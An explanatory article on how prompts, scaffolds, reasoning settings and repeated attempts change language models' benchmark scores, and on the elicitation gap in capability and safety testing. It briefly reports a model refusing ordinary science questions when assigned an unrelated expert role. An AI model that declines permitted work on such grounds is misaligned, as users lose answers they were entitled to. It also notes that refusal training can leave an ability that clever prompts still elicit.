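# How prompts, scaffolds and user skill change what language models can do, and what this means for evaluation

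## What is the difference between a language model and the system people use?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell products that let people use such a model through a chat window. Other software in these products determines what text the model receives and what happens to the text it produces. Changing that software, or the wording of the request, can enable the same model to complete a task it previously failed. For instance, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one OpenAI model scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games under one setup and 99.9% on the same set under another.

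A company choosing a product, a government office testing for dangerous abilities, and someone who tried a chatbot once and gave up have each observed a model in one setup. It is harder than it looks to infer from this what the model would do in other setups.

### From the keyboard to the answer

Suppose a shop owner attaches a file of 4,000 orders to a chat and types, "Which month brought in the most money?" The owner has written only part of the **prompt**, the text that goes to the model. The product's software starts the prompt with a **system prompt**, a set of standing instructions from the company that runs the product. It often adds descriptions of the available tools too. The owner usually sees none of this added text.

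A tokenizer then cuts the whole text into **tokens**, which are words or pieces of words. These go to the model itself, which is a mathematical function. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, write it as p_θ, where θ stands for the numbers fixed by training. It maps a list of tokens to a list of scores, one for every token in its vocabulary. Other code turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the list and runs the function again, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 runs. The list has a maximum length, called the **context window**. If 4,000 orders don't fit, the software must choose which to include.

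Many current models are **reasoning models**, whose training leads them to work through a problem in intermediate text before they answer. A setting called **reasoning effort** controls how much of that text they may produce. This setting matters enough that ARC Prize, a nonprofit that publishes reasoning tests for AI, often runs the same model at several effort levels.

Adding up thousands of figures in running text is slow and error-prone, and a short program would do it better. The model cannot run a program, but it can output a **tool call**, which is text in an agreed format that requests an action from outside software. The product's software detects the request, runs the program on the file, appends the result to the list of tokens and calls the model again. If the program crashes, the software appends the error message instead, and the model may then output a corrected program. When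 the model's output contains no tool call, the software shows it to the owner as the answer, which in this case is "November".

The software that does all this is the **scaffold** (many researchers say "harness"). *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) defines it as something that keeps the model fixed but calls it repeatedly, stores information between calls and chooses later queries based on earlier answers. An **agent** is a model in a scaffold that lets it act repeatedly and receive the results. According to Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, the scaffold determines what goes into the context window, how to interpret the output, whether to retry after an error, how to shorten a long history and when to stop. They also note that the model retains nothing between steps except what the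 scaffold puts back in. A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation because the software supplies it again, in full or shortened.

### Scores, setups and the elicitation gap

A **benchmark** is a collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Zhang and colleagues write a benchmark score as B(M, H), the score of model M under scaffold H. H can conveniently stand for the whole setup: prompt, scaffold, tools, reasoning effort and number of attempts. Published tables tend to print a model's name beside the score, as if the score were a property of the model alone.

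H is never empty, even when testers say they use no scaffold. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the puzzle games mentioned above, said that official scores would use none. The test still needed a system prompt telling the model that it was playing a game and should win, a rule for extracting a move from each reply, and a rule for carrying the reply forward to the next turn. Another tester could have chosen differently, and ARC Prize itself has since done so. It now reports results under two labelled setups because, it says, they answer different questions. One lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The other, which produced the 99.9% result, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

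Evaluators call the search for a good H **elicitation**. For the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the British government's AI testing body, it covers everything from better prompts and tools to setups in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. The **elicitation gap** is then the distance between the score someone observed and the best score anyone knows how to get:

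gap(M, H) = B(M, H*) − B(M, H), where H* is the best setup known for M.

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe one model tested on one benchmark under three setups. The last column assumes that someone has since discovered a fourth setup that scores 85%.

| Setup | Score | Gap at first | Gap after the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 40% | 30 points | 45 points |
| Question plus advice on method | 50% | 20 points | 35 points |
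| Advice plus a tool for running code | 70% | 0 points | 15 points |

The model is the same in the last two columns. The gap depends on what people know at the time, so a gap of zero means only that nobody has done better yet. Chance can also make a score too high, because a tester who tries fifty setups on the same hundred questions and keeps the highest score has partly selected for luck.

The system around a model can change its benchmark scores enormously or hardly at all. OpenAI tripled its scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark by enabling two settings (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of programming, the choice among three scaffolds explained 0.3% of the variation in which tasks got solved.

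### Three meanings of "the model can do it"

With this notation it is easier to pull apart some claims that ordinary speech runs together. Someone who says that a model can do a task may mean that:

- it does so by default, in the product as it comes and with an ordinary request;
- it does so under some setup that people already know;
- it could do so under a setup that nobody has found.

If the pass mark is 60%, the invented model fails by default but passes under a known setup. If the mark is 80%, the model could already reach it before anyone discovered the fourth setup, but nobody had grounds to say so.

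The claims also need different evidence. Trying the product often enough establishes what it does by default. A claim about a known setup needs a demonstration that other people can repeat. A claim about undiscovered setups can be proved by one success but not refuted by any number of failures, because there is always another setup to try. A safety tester who reports that a model cannot do something dangerous has shown only that they did not find a setup in which it does. The AI Security Institute says it invests in elicitation for this reason, since a tester who stops too early may underestimate what skilled or malicious users could get out of the same model.

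Some researchers require more than a single success before they call something a capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if the model's average score across a range of questions and prompts is well above a baseline, and small rewordings make no difference. It separates latent capabilities, which prompting or direct intervention on the model's internal state can bring out, from absent ones, which require further training. But a tester whose every attempt has failed can't tell from the failures whether the capability is latent or absent.

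### Competence and performance

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that comparisons of humans with machines had mostly neglected the distinction. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" and has made an error of performance, whereas an English speaker who understands no Mandarin lacks the competence.

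To tell whether a failure comes from a missing ability or from an obstacle to showing it, researchers remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Babies may drop their favourite toys because they don't know that unsupported things fall, or because they have poor control of their hands. So psychologists showed them puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated. The babies stared longer at the floating ones, so they did know that unsupported things fall. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, but this may be because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people and taught him sign language. Nim picked up some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which made the failure look much more like a real lack of ability.

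Firestone's examples involving machines come from image recognition. One program had to choose from a fixed list of labels, which helps explain why it labelled a pattern of meaningless bars "crossword puzzle". When experimenters gave people a few labels to choose from, the people agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.

In B(M, H), competence belongs to M, and many of the obstacles are in H. The parallel is imperfect because the puppet show gave the babies only a way to reveal what they knew, while a tool for running code gives a model a way to do arithmetic that it may not otherwise have. Some changes of setup remove an obstacle and others add an ability, but both raise the score.

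Harding and Sharadin define the model more exactly, as the bare function p_θ, and treat everything else, including the tokenizer, as background conditions. Reliable success under some set of conditions is not enough to show that a model can do a task, though they think most practitioners hold that it is. For example, a model told to output 57 whatever the question will correctly answer a request for the sum of 23 and 34 without doing any addition.

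Harding and Sharadin repair this by saying that a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". They make no claim about intentions. An output counts as a try when the best explanation of it is that it was directed at the task. They propose a behavioural check for this, in which the output should change when something relevant to the task changes (23 becomes 24) and stay the same when something irrelevant changes ("+" becomes "plus"). The model instructed to output 57 fails the first part of the check. An evaluator following this procedure discards the non-attempts and measures the success rate among the rest. If few attempts remain, the evidence is weak.

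The account separates some effects that a score alone combines. Worked examples in a prompt help partly by getting the model to attempt the right task. Asking for step-by-step work raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly reduces attempts and leaves the ability in place, which is why a cleverly worded prompt can sometimes still elicit it. If a model refuses so thoroughly that no prompt ever produces an attempt, most people would say it has lost the ability, but under the definition it may still have it. Harding and Sharadin concede this problem and suggest an amendment. Their check is also hard to apply to a task like translation, where almost any change to the input is relevant.

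### When the scaffold does the task itself

If H may contain anything, any model can get any score. To demonstrate this, the makers of ARC-AGI-3 released a scaffold that scores 100% on all of their public games by replaying moves that humans had recorded. It would get the same score with any model attached, or with none. A less blatant scaffold might contain a strategy that its programmer worked out in advance, and the objection is that a high score then measures the programmer's skill rather than the model's.

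One way to decide whether to credit the model with a result is to ask whether the scaffold contains knowledge of the particular task. The shop owner's scaffold contains none. It runs whatever code the model outputs and returns the result, and it would do the same for a physics problem. It is therefore fair to say that the model can find the best month when it has a tool for running code. The replay scaffold does contain knowledge of the task, since its recordings are useless for anything else.

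Evaluators can apply the test by reading the scaffold's code and prompts for anything that would be false or pointless on a different task, or by running the scaffold unchanged on tasks its designers had not seen. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a trial of the second kind, in which researchers built scaffolds around three games and then tested them on the full public set. With one of these scaffolds, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but it scored 0% on another game with or without the scaffold. The report's conclusion that such scaffolds do not carry over to unseen games seems a little strong, because neither of these games was among the original three and the scaffold still helped on one of them. But since it helped on only one, it evidently contains something that suits that game.

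Prompts and scaffolds can supply an agent with more or less knowledge of a task. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) proposes a ladder that runs from an open instruction, through a broad prompt and a list of skills, to a fully scripted pipeline. Success near the bottom shows that the agent can discover a method, while success near the top shows that it can carry out and adapt a method somebody else supplied. Both are worth knowing, so a failed test is a reason to describe the result more narrowly, and to discard it only in the extreme case.

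Task knowledge in a scaffold can also be hard to spot. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) examines why a scaffold specialised for the ARC-AGI-3 games can beat a general one even when both have the relevant information about the games. The specialised scaffold sorts observations by level and attempt and has a policy for when to restart. Neither feature contains facts about how to solve any puzzle, but someone who knew what these games were like chose them. Checking a scaffold for task knowledge therefore requires looking at how it organises information as well as the information it contains.

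The boundary between M and H can also move. Getting a model to write out its reasoning began as a technique that outside researchers applied to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into a model, o1. As a rule of thumb, Harding and Sharadin count whatever stays fixed across all evaluations of a model as part of that model. Testers of a commercial model often can't choose where to draw the boundary, because the company may be running its own tools behind the interface, where outsiders can't inspect them or switch them off.

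## How much does the wording of a prompt matter?

The prompt is the part of the setup that users control most directly, and people have collected tricks for writing it since GPT-3. Some of these tricks greatly raised the scores of 2022 models. Most do little for current models, whose training already produces the behaviour the tricks were meant to elicit. The facts and criteria a prompt supplies still matter a great deal.

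### Worked examples

A **few-shot prompt** puts a few solved examples before the new case, while a **zero-shot prompt** contains none. The shop owner could sort customer messages with this one:

> "My parcel never came": delivery
>
> "The zip broke on the first day": quality
>
> "The box had someone else's order in it":

After two messages, each with a one-word label, the most likely continuation is another one-word label. The examples do not change the model, and they work only while they are in the prompt.

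The accuracy of early models depended heavily on the order of the examples in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier finding that reordering the examples could raise GPT-3's accuracy on one benchmark from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

### Asking for the working

Few-shot examples usually gave answers without the working. Wei and colleagues included the working, which they called a **chain of thought**. In one of their examples, a man has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the answer shows that the cans hold 6 balls before adding 5 and 6. They then asked the model how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example gave only the answer. When the example included the working, the model first wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and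 then gave the right answer, 9.

The working helps because once the text contains "6 tennis balls", the 6 is part of the input to the next step. Wei and colleagues tested rival explanations. In one test, the model wrote a row of dots the same length as the equation it needed before answering. This gave it more computation but no intermediate results, and accuracy stayed at about the baseline. Putting the working after the answer didn't help either. The technique also needed a large model, with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical working and did worse than when they answered directly.

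A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that the examples were dispensable. They placed a short phrase at the start of the answer and let the model continue. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%. Eight ordinary examples without working had reached only 33.8%, though eight with working reached 93.0%. They also tried other phrases:

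| Start of the answer | Accuracy on MultiArith |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "First," | 77.3% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% |
| No phrase | 17.7% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% |

The phrases that helped were ones that might plausibly come before a worked solution. This is easier to explain as the model continuing the text than as the model following an instruction, since "First," isn't an instruction.

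Some of the gains that Kojima and colleagues measured depended on the wording of a second prompt, which extracted the final answer after the reasoning. They tried two wordings. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy rose from 12.7% without reasoning to 54.8% with it under one wording, but fell from 54.3% to 52.3% under the other. A score of 12.7% is far below chance, so the model had presumably failed to give its answers in a form that the scoring code could read. The apparent gain of 42 points came mostly or entirely from fixing that.

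### Colons, capitals and spaces

Even changing a prompt's format without changing its words can change a model's score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a small grammar of plausible formats that could change "Passage:" to "PASSAGE:", replace a colon with a dash, put fields on new lines or number the options differently. They drew ten formats for each of 53 classification tasks, kept the examples and their order fixed, and measured the gap between the best and worst scores. The median gap was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B.

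A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so the ranking of two models could depend on the format used. If LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that another format would reverse the order by at least as much. In about three quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, so a tester who used only one format could have published the wrong ranking with statistical support.

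In 2023, larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the effect of a prompt's wording. The effect has since weakened, at least on questions with a definite answer, largely because models now write out their reasoning whatever the prompt looks like.

### How training absorbed the trick

A model like text-davinci-002 was unlikely to follow a bare question with a worked solution unless the prompt included a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". Training can make worked solutions likely without the phrase by changing the model's parameters. One way is to train on many worked solutions. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) points out that the training data of modern models contains many of them, so these models write out their steps unprompted. Another way is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts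 and training makes the successful ones more likely. Attempts with good working succeed more often, so working becomes more common even if nobody demonstrates it. A user who adds the phrase now asks for what the model would have done anyway, and an instruction to reason in a particular way may conflict with the way the model learned.

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, gave 36 models the same questions in three ways. In the first, they asked for step-by-step reasoning. In the second, they asked for the final answer alone. In the third, they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and cut the model off after at most 16 tokens, which left no room for working. Asking for the answer alone often failed to prevent reasoning. 29 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) still gave long answers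 a third of the time when told not to show any working under any circumstances.

Their most accurate model was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode switched off. On competition mathematics, asking it to reason step by step raised its score by 2.7 points compared with asking for the answer alone, and by 16.0 points compared with the forced short answer. So reasoning still helps this model a lot, even though asking for it adds little. Studies that report a small benefit from chain of thought may be measuring only the effect of asking, since 16 of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues reviewed did nothing to stop the model from reasoning in the baseline. Users can no longer switch reasoning off at all in the current flagship models of three leading developers.

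The same experiment helps explain why adding examples to a prompt can now lower accuracy. Five examples with bare answers lowered average accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 5.7 points when the models could answer freely, but raised it by 2.9 points when they were forced to give a short answer. The models copied the format of the examples, which cut the share of long answers from 43.7% to 4.0% and suppressed their reasoning.

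The change has been uneven across models. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared older and newer models on 218 Python programming tasks. Elaborate prompts helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5 Turbo or made its results worse, but the newer of two small Qwen models still gained substantially from worked examples. All of these models are now old. *Beyond Poetry* (2026) tested models on writing maqamat, a classical form of Arabic literature. Examples helped GPT-4o, made little difference to the newer GPT-5.4-mini, and disrupted the output of the weaker open-weight models, so weaker models do not always gain more from examples.

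### Politeness and pretended expertise

A group at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania has tested popular prompting advice in a series of reports. In the first, *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 PhD-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark, asking each question 100 times under each of four prompts. One prompt began with "Please" and another with "I order you". GPT-4o's success rate differed between these two by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Over the whole test these differences cancelled out, and GPT-4o's success rate did not differ significantly between the two wordings. Someone who tries both on a single question can therefore see a large, repeatable effect and wrongly conclude that it holds in general.

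An instruction about how to format the answer had a larger effect. Removing it lowered the share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly on all 100 attempts by 8.6 percentage points, and the share for GPT-4o mini by 12.1 points. The instruction made the models more consistent, but it hardly changed the share of questions they answered correctly most of the time.

Another common tip is to assign the model a role, as in "You are a world-class expert in physics". The idea is that experts' writing is more often correct, so prompting a model to write like an expert should also make its answers more accurate. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Playing Pretend*, the fourth Wharton report, on six models, including the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini. They ran twelve prompts 25 times each on the 198 science questions and on 300 questions about engineering, law and chemistry.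 On the science questions, no expert role reliably helped any model, even when the expertise matched the subject. On the other 300 questions, five expert roles modestly improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's results, but no other model improved significantly.

However, o4-mini was less accurate on the science questions when given the role of a layperson, a young child or a toddler. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when given the role of an expert in an unrelated subject, declined to answer in about 10 of every 25 attempts, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. Basil and colleagues say a role may still help set tone or perspective, which their tests did not measure. AI companies' guides still recommend roles. Lennart Meincke, who worked on both reports, said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that people had expected a lot from personas when language models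 first appeared but that "it matters less today".

Results from stronger models support the same conclusion. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with no special prompt, with an expert role and with a constrained answer format. All nine scores fell between 97.8% and 98.8%. The prompts could hardly have raised scores this high, but they could have lowered them substantially and did not.

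There are exceptions, especially where the task involves long calculation. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) tested models on calculating voltages and power in a small electrical network by repeated approximation. One change of prompt format raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error by 73% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 13%. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 50 test cases, but Sclar and colleagues also found in 2023 that a format can help one model and hurt another.

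### Letting software write the prompt

Since nobody can reliably predict which wording will suit which model, some researchers use software to search for a good prompt. With DSPy, a widely used framework, a programmer specifies the input, the desired output and how to score it, and the software looks for instructions and examples that score well. One of its methods runs the model on practice questions, keeps the successful outputs as worked examples, tries random sets of these in the prompt and returns the set that scores best.

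The method of Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, uses written feedback as well as scores. It works as follows:

1. Split the practice questions into a feedback set and a validation set. Put the starting prompt into a pool and score it on every validation question.
2. Choose a prompt from the pool. For each validation question, find the prompts that do best on it. Drop any that another prompt equals everywhere and beats somewhere. Draw one of the rest at random, with better odds for those that lead on more questions.
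3. Run the chosen prompt on a few feedback questions, and save the model's full output, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message from a program that crashed.
4. Give all of this to a language model and ask it to revise the prompt.
5. Run the revised prompt on the same few questions. If the average score rises, score the new prompt on the validation set and add it to the pool. Otherwise discard it.
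6. Go back to step 2 until the budget of runs is spent, then return the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

A search that always revises the current best prompt is simpler, but it tends to get stuck on one idea. On four tasks with a small Qwen model, it gained an average of 6 points, compared with 12 for the method in step 2.

One of the tasks was to answer questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles. The system searches once, summarises the results and then searches again. The starting prompt for the second search was little more than an instruction to write a query based on the question and the summary. The optimised prompt is about a page long. It explains that the first search usually covers only one of the things the question is about, and that the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the summary gives the population of a parish but the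 question is about the whole region, the query should name the region. With optimised prompts throughout the system, GPT-4.1 Mini's score on this task rose from 38% to 69%, and its average over six tasks rose from 53.0 to 65.2.

That page is the kind of briefing a sensible manager would give a new researcher. Prompts optimised for the small Qwen model also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, so most of the gain seems to come from information about the task rather than from phrases that happen to suit one model.

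Agrawal and colleagues also searched for harmless-looking additions that would lower the score. A prompt containing trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's score from 76% to 10% on 30 competition mathematics problems. Most of the responses ended with the placeholder from the instructions instead of an answer. Nobody would write this prompt by accident, but it shows that a recent model can still lose most of its marks because of an answer-format instruction.

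### Fixed prompts and published scores

Public rankings usually give every model the same prompt, which is fair only if the prompt suits them equally. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks from HELM, a well-known evaluation framework. It compared HELM's fixed prompt with four alternatives, from a plain restatement to prompts optimised with DSPy. The best alternative for each model beat the fixed prompt by 6 points on average, and the models' ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks.

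The averages over all models and benchmarks indicate where the gain came from:

| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| HELM's fixed prompt | 60.5% |
| The same instruction in DSPy's layout | 61.4% |
| Plus a request for step-by-step reasoning | 66.2% |
| Plus optimised examples and instructions | 66.3% |

The fixed prompt did not include an instruction to reason, and adding one accounts for nearly all of the difference. With the fixed prompt, o3 Mini, the only reasoning model in the study, worked through the problems while the other five models mostly didn't, and it gained only 2.3 points from a better prompt. On a test of medical calculations, it led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% with the fixed prompt, but the lead disappeared once Claude was prompted to reason. Aali and colleagues also chose each model's best prompt by its score on the test questions themselves, which slightly inflates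 the results for the alternative prompts. The leading models now all reason by default, so leaving out this instruction should understate their performance much less.

Evaluators don't all use the same fixed prompt for a given benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the code that four software libraries use to run GPQA Diamond. One library's prompt still includes "Let's think step by step", another has a similar instruction in different words, and two have no such instruction. Their default settings for randomness differ as well. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and this setting for gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That six-point range is about twelve of the benchmark's 198 questions. It can't be confidently attributed to the prompts, because the differences were not statistically significant and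 scores varied by about as much when nothing in the code changed.

Companies that host open-weight models caused more problems than prompt wording did. Some returned empty or truncated answers. In one case the reasoning-effort setting never reached the host, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high. A tester who trusted those scores would have concluded that reasoning effort doesn't affect the model's performance.

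### Facts, goals and criteria

Multiple-choice exams are an odd place to study prompts, because each question already contains everything needed to answer it except the knowledge and reasoning that the exam is meant to test. Most requests at work are not like that. If the shop owner types "Reply to this complaint", the model has no way of knowing that the customer has complained twice before or what the shop is willing to offer. A fuller prompt might be:

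> Reply to this customer, who has already complained twice. Offer a refund or a replacement, but no discount. She is not a native speaker, so use simple English. Stay under 100 words and end with our phone number, which is in the signature below.

A well-specified prompt states the facts, the audience, the constraints and the form of the answer. Users often leave these details out, but no amount of training could make them unnecessary. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared raw prompts with versions improved by a checklist, on summarising, planning, explaining and coding with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The improved prompts averaged 7.50 out of 8 for quality, and the raw ones 5.67. Prompts that had the model ask a clarifying question first averaged 6.67. Part of the scale measured compliance, which favours prompts that state their requirements, but users who have requirements care about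 compliance too.

According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of these models, later models are still sensitive to prompts, but in different ways from GPT-3. They may no longer need carefully made examples, but their responses can still change with the requested format or with criteria that the user leaves implicit.

*ArguAgent* (2026) separates the effect of better criteria from that of better models in a system that scores school students' scientific arguments. The developers identified five principles that experts apply when they use the scoring guide and beginners miss, and added them to the prompt. The prompt accounted for 89% of the improvement in scoring and newer models for 11%. With the same prompt, GPT-4o mini and the much later GPT-5.1 agreed with human scorers almost equally well (0.686 and 0.687 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The split would have been different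 with a better first prompt or a harder task, and the newer GPT-5.2 recognised more of the most sophisticated arguments than GPT-5.1, 64% against 45%. But even a stronger model needs a prompt that explains what these particular teachers count as a good argument.

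## What is gained by splitting a task into steps or trying it many times?

Even with a clear prompt, a model sometimes makes mistakes, and more steps mean more chances for error. Suppose the shop owner wants the model to enter 100 supplier invoices into the accounts, and it gets each one right with probability p = 0.99. If errors are independent, the probability of getting n steps right in a row is p^n. For 100 invoices this is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so most batches would contain at least one error.

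One remedy is for the scaffold to run each step three times and keep the answer that at least two runs agree on. The majority is right when all three runs are right, which has probability p³, or when exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The sum, 3p² − 2p³, is about 0.9997 for p = 0.99, and the whole batch then comes out right about 97% of the time.

The vote has to happen at each step. Running the whole batch three times and comparing the finished accounts takes the same amount of computation, but each run has a 37% chance of being perfect, and the chance that at least two of the three are perfect is only 30%. Majority voting improves reliability only when a single attempt succeeds more than half the time, so it helps on a step with a 99% success rate but hurts on a whole task with a 37% success rate.

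### When errors are not independent

The same average accuracy of 99% per step can lead to quite different results for the whole task. If the model misreads one supplier's date format every time, one invoice in every batch is wrong, so every batch fails. Voting doesn't help because all three runs make the same mistake. But if the model misreads the owner's instructions in one batch out of a hundred and otherwise makes no errors, 99 batches in 100 are perfect without any voting. To predict performance on a long task, a tester needs to know how the errors cluster as well as how common they are.

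The formula p^n also assumes that a single error makes the whole task fail. An agent that gets good feedback can correct its mistakes, so it may do better than the formula predicts.

Shared errors limit the value of extra votes. If every pair of N measurements has the same correlation ρ, their average is as informative as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent measurements. With ρ = 0.3, ten votes are worth 2.7 independent votes, and adding more can never raise that above about 3.3. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate this limit for a team of agents from a small pilot run. Some teams keep gaining independent evidence with each new agent and others reach a hard ceiling, so the estimate could help a developer decide whether to pay for a hundred agents.

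### Trying the whole task again

A user can also repeat the whole task and keep one success. With k independent tries, the probability that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.2, ten tries give 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Evaluators call this measure pass@k.

If a model has a 20% chance of answering correctly on each try, ten independent tries have an 89% chance of including at least one right answer. A programmer with good tests can run all ten programs and keep the one that passes. But a patient who asks ten times what is causing a rash, then picks one of the diagnoses at random, still has only a 20% chance of being right.

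Most checking falls somewhere between these cases. Suppose a checker accepts a right answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, and the user keeps trying until the checker accepts something. The accepted answer is right with probability

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose each try has a 20% chance of being right, and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. An answer it accepts then has a 69% chance of being right. More tries cannot raise that figure, but a checker that accepts only 1% of wrong answers would raise it to 96%. If the checker accepts wrong answers as often as right ones, the figure stays at 20%, and the user gains nothing from the extra tries.

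Repeated tries also help little when p is very small. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a task of 1,023 steps succeeds about once in 29,000 tries, so a hundred tries would have a 0.3% chance of producing a success.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, disks start stacked in order of size on one of three pegs. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves while the rules stay the same.

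In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models without tools on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles, which involved swapping two rows of checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river and restacking blocks. They compared models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with counterparts that did not reason before answering. The models could produce up to 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked every move. The non-reasoning models did as well or better on small puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Both fell to about zero on large puzzles, and the collapse began at seven or eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Repeated tries didn't help at that point, however much computation the researchers allowed.

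Two other findings suggested that the failures were more than occasional slips. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models produced less reasoning text, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same size. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed reasoning abilities that generalise to harder problems.

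Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, argued that the test design had caused much of the collapse. At about ten tokens per move, a full solution fits within 64,000 tokens only up to 12 or 13 disks, and the original experiments had used more. Some models stopped listing moves and wrote that the pattern continued and the full list would be too long. The river puzzle had no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet models got zero for failing to solve it. Lawsen then asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. They wrote correct programs in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics.

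The Apple team later dropped the unsolvable river puzzles and the towers with more than 12 disks. Most of the collapse remained, because it had started well below those sizes. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came before the token limit and suggests that the models stopped before they had to. That could explain an unfinished list but not an illegal move near the beginning. The correct programs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because solutions to this puzzle are very common in textbooks and online, and a model could reproduce one without working it out.

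In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time from the position it had reached, so that it never had to write out a long solution at once. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse, struggling from four disks onwards and often moving the same disks back and forth. On the river puzzle, the model reliably took 100 pairs across with a boat for four, but had difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The difficulty evidently came from the smaller boat, which allows fewer workable sequences of crossings, rather than from the length of the solution.

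For the Tower of Hanoi, accumulated error may be enough to explain the collapse. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, had three reasoning models carry out long repetitive procedures. For the puzzle, they gave the models an explicit rule for choosing each move and shuffled the disks' labels so that memorised solutions would not work, but accuracy still collapsed. The formula p^n fitted their results badly because the errors were correlated. They propose that small inaccuracies in the model's attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens when computing the next one, build up over the task, and that the model outputs a wrong token once their total passes a threshold.

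Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and a number q that reflects how many wrong tokens are plausible. For q = 2 and a task of length c, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

The next table compares this with independent errors, after setting both to the same accuracy at 100 steps.

| Steps | Independent errors | Accumulating errors (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
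| 200 | 40% | 22% |

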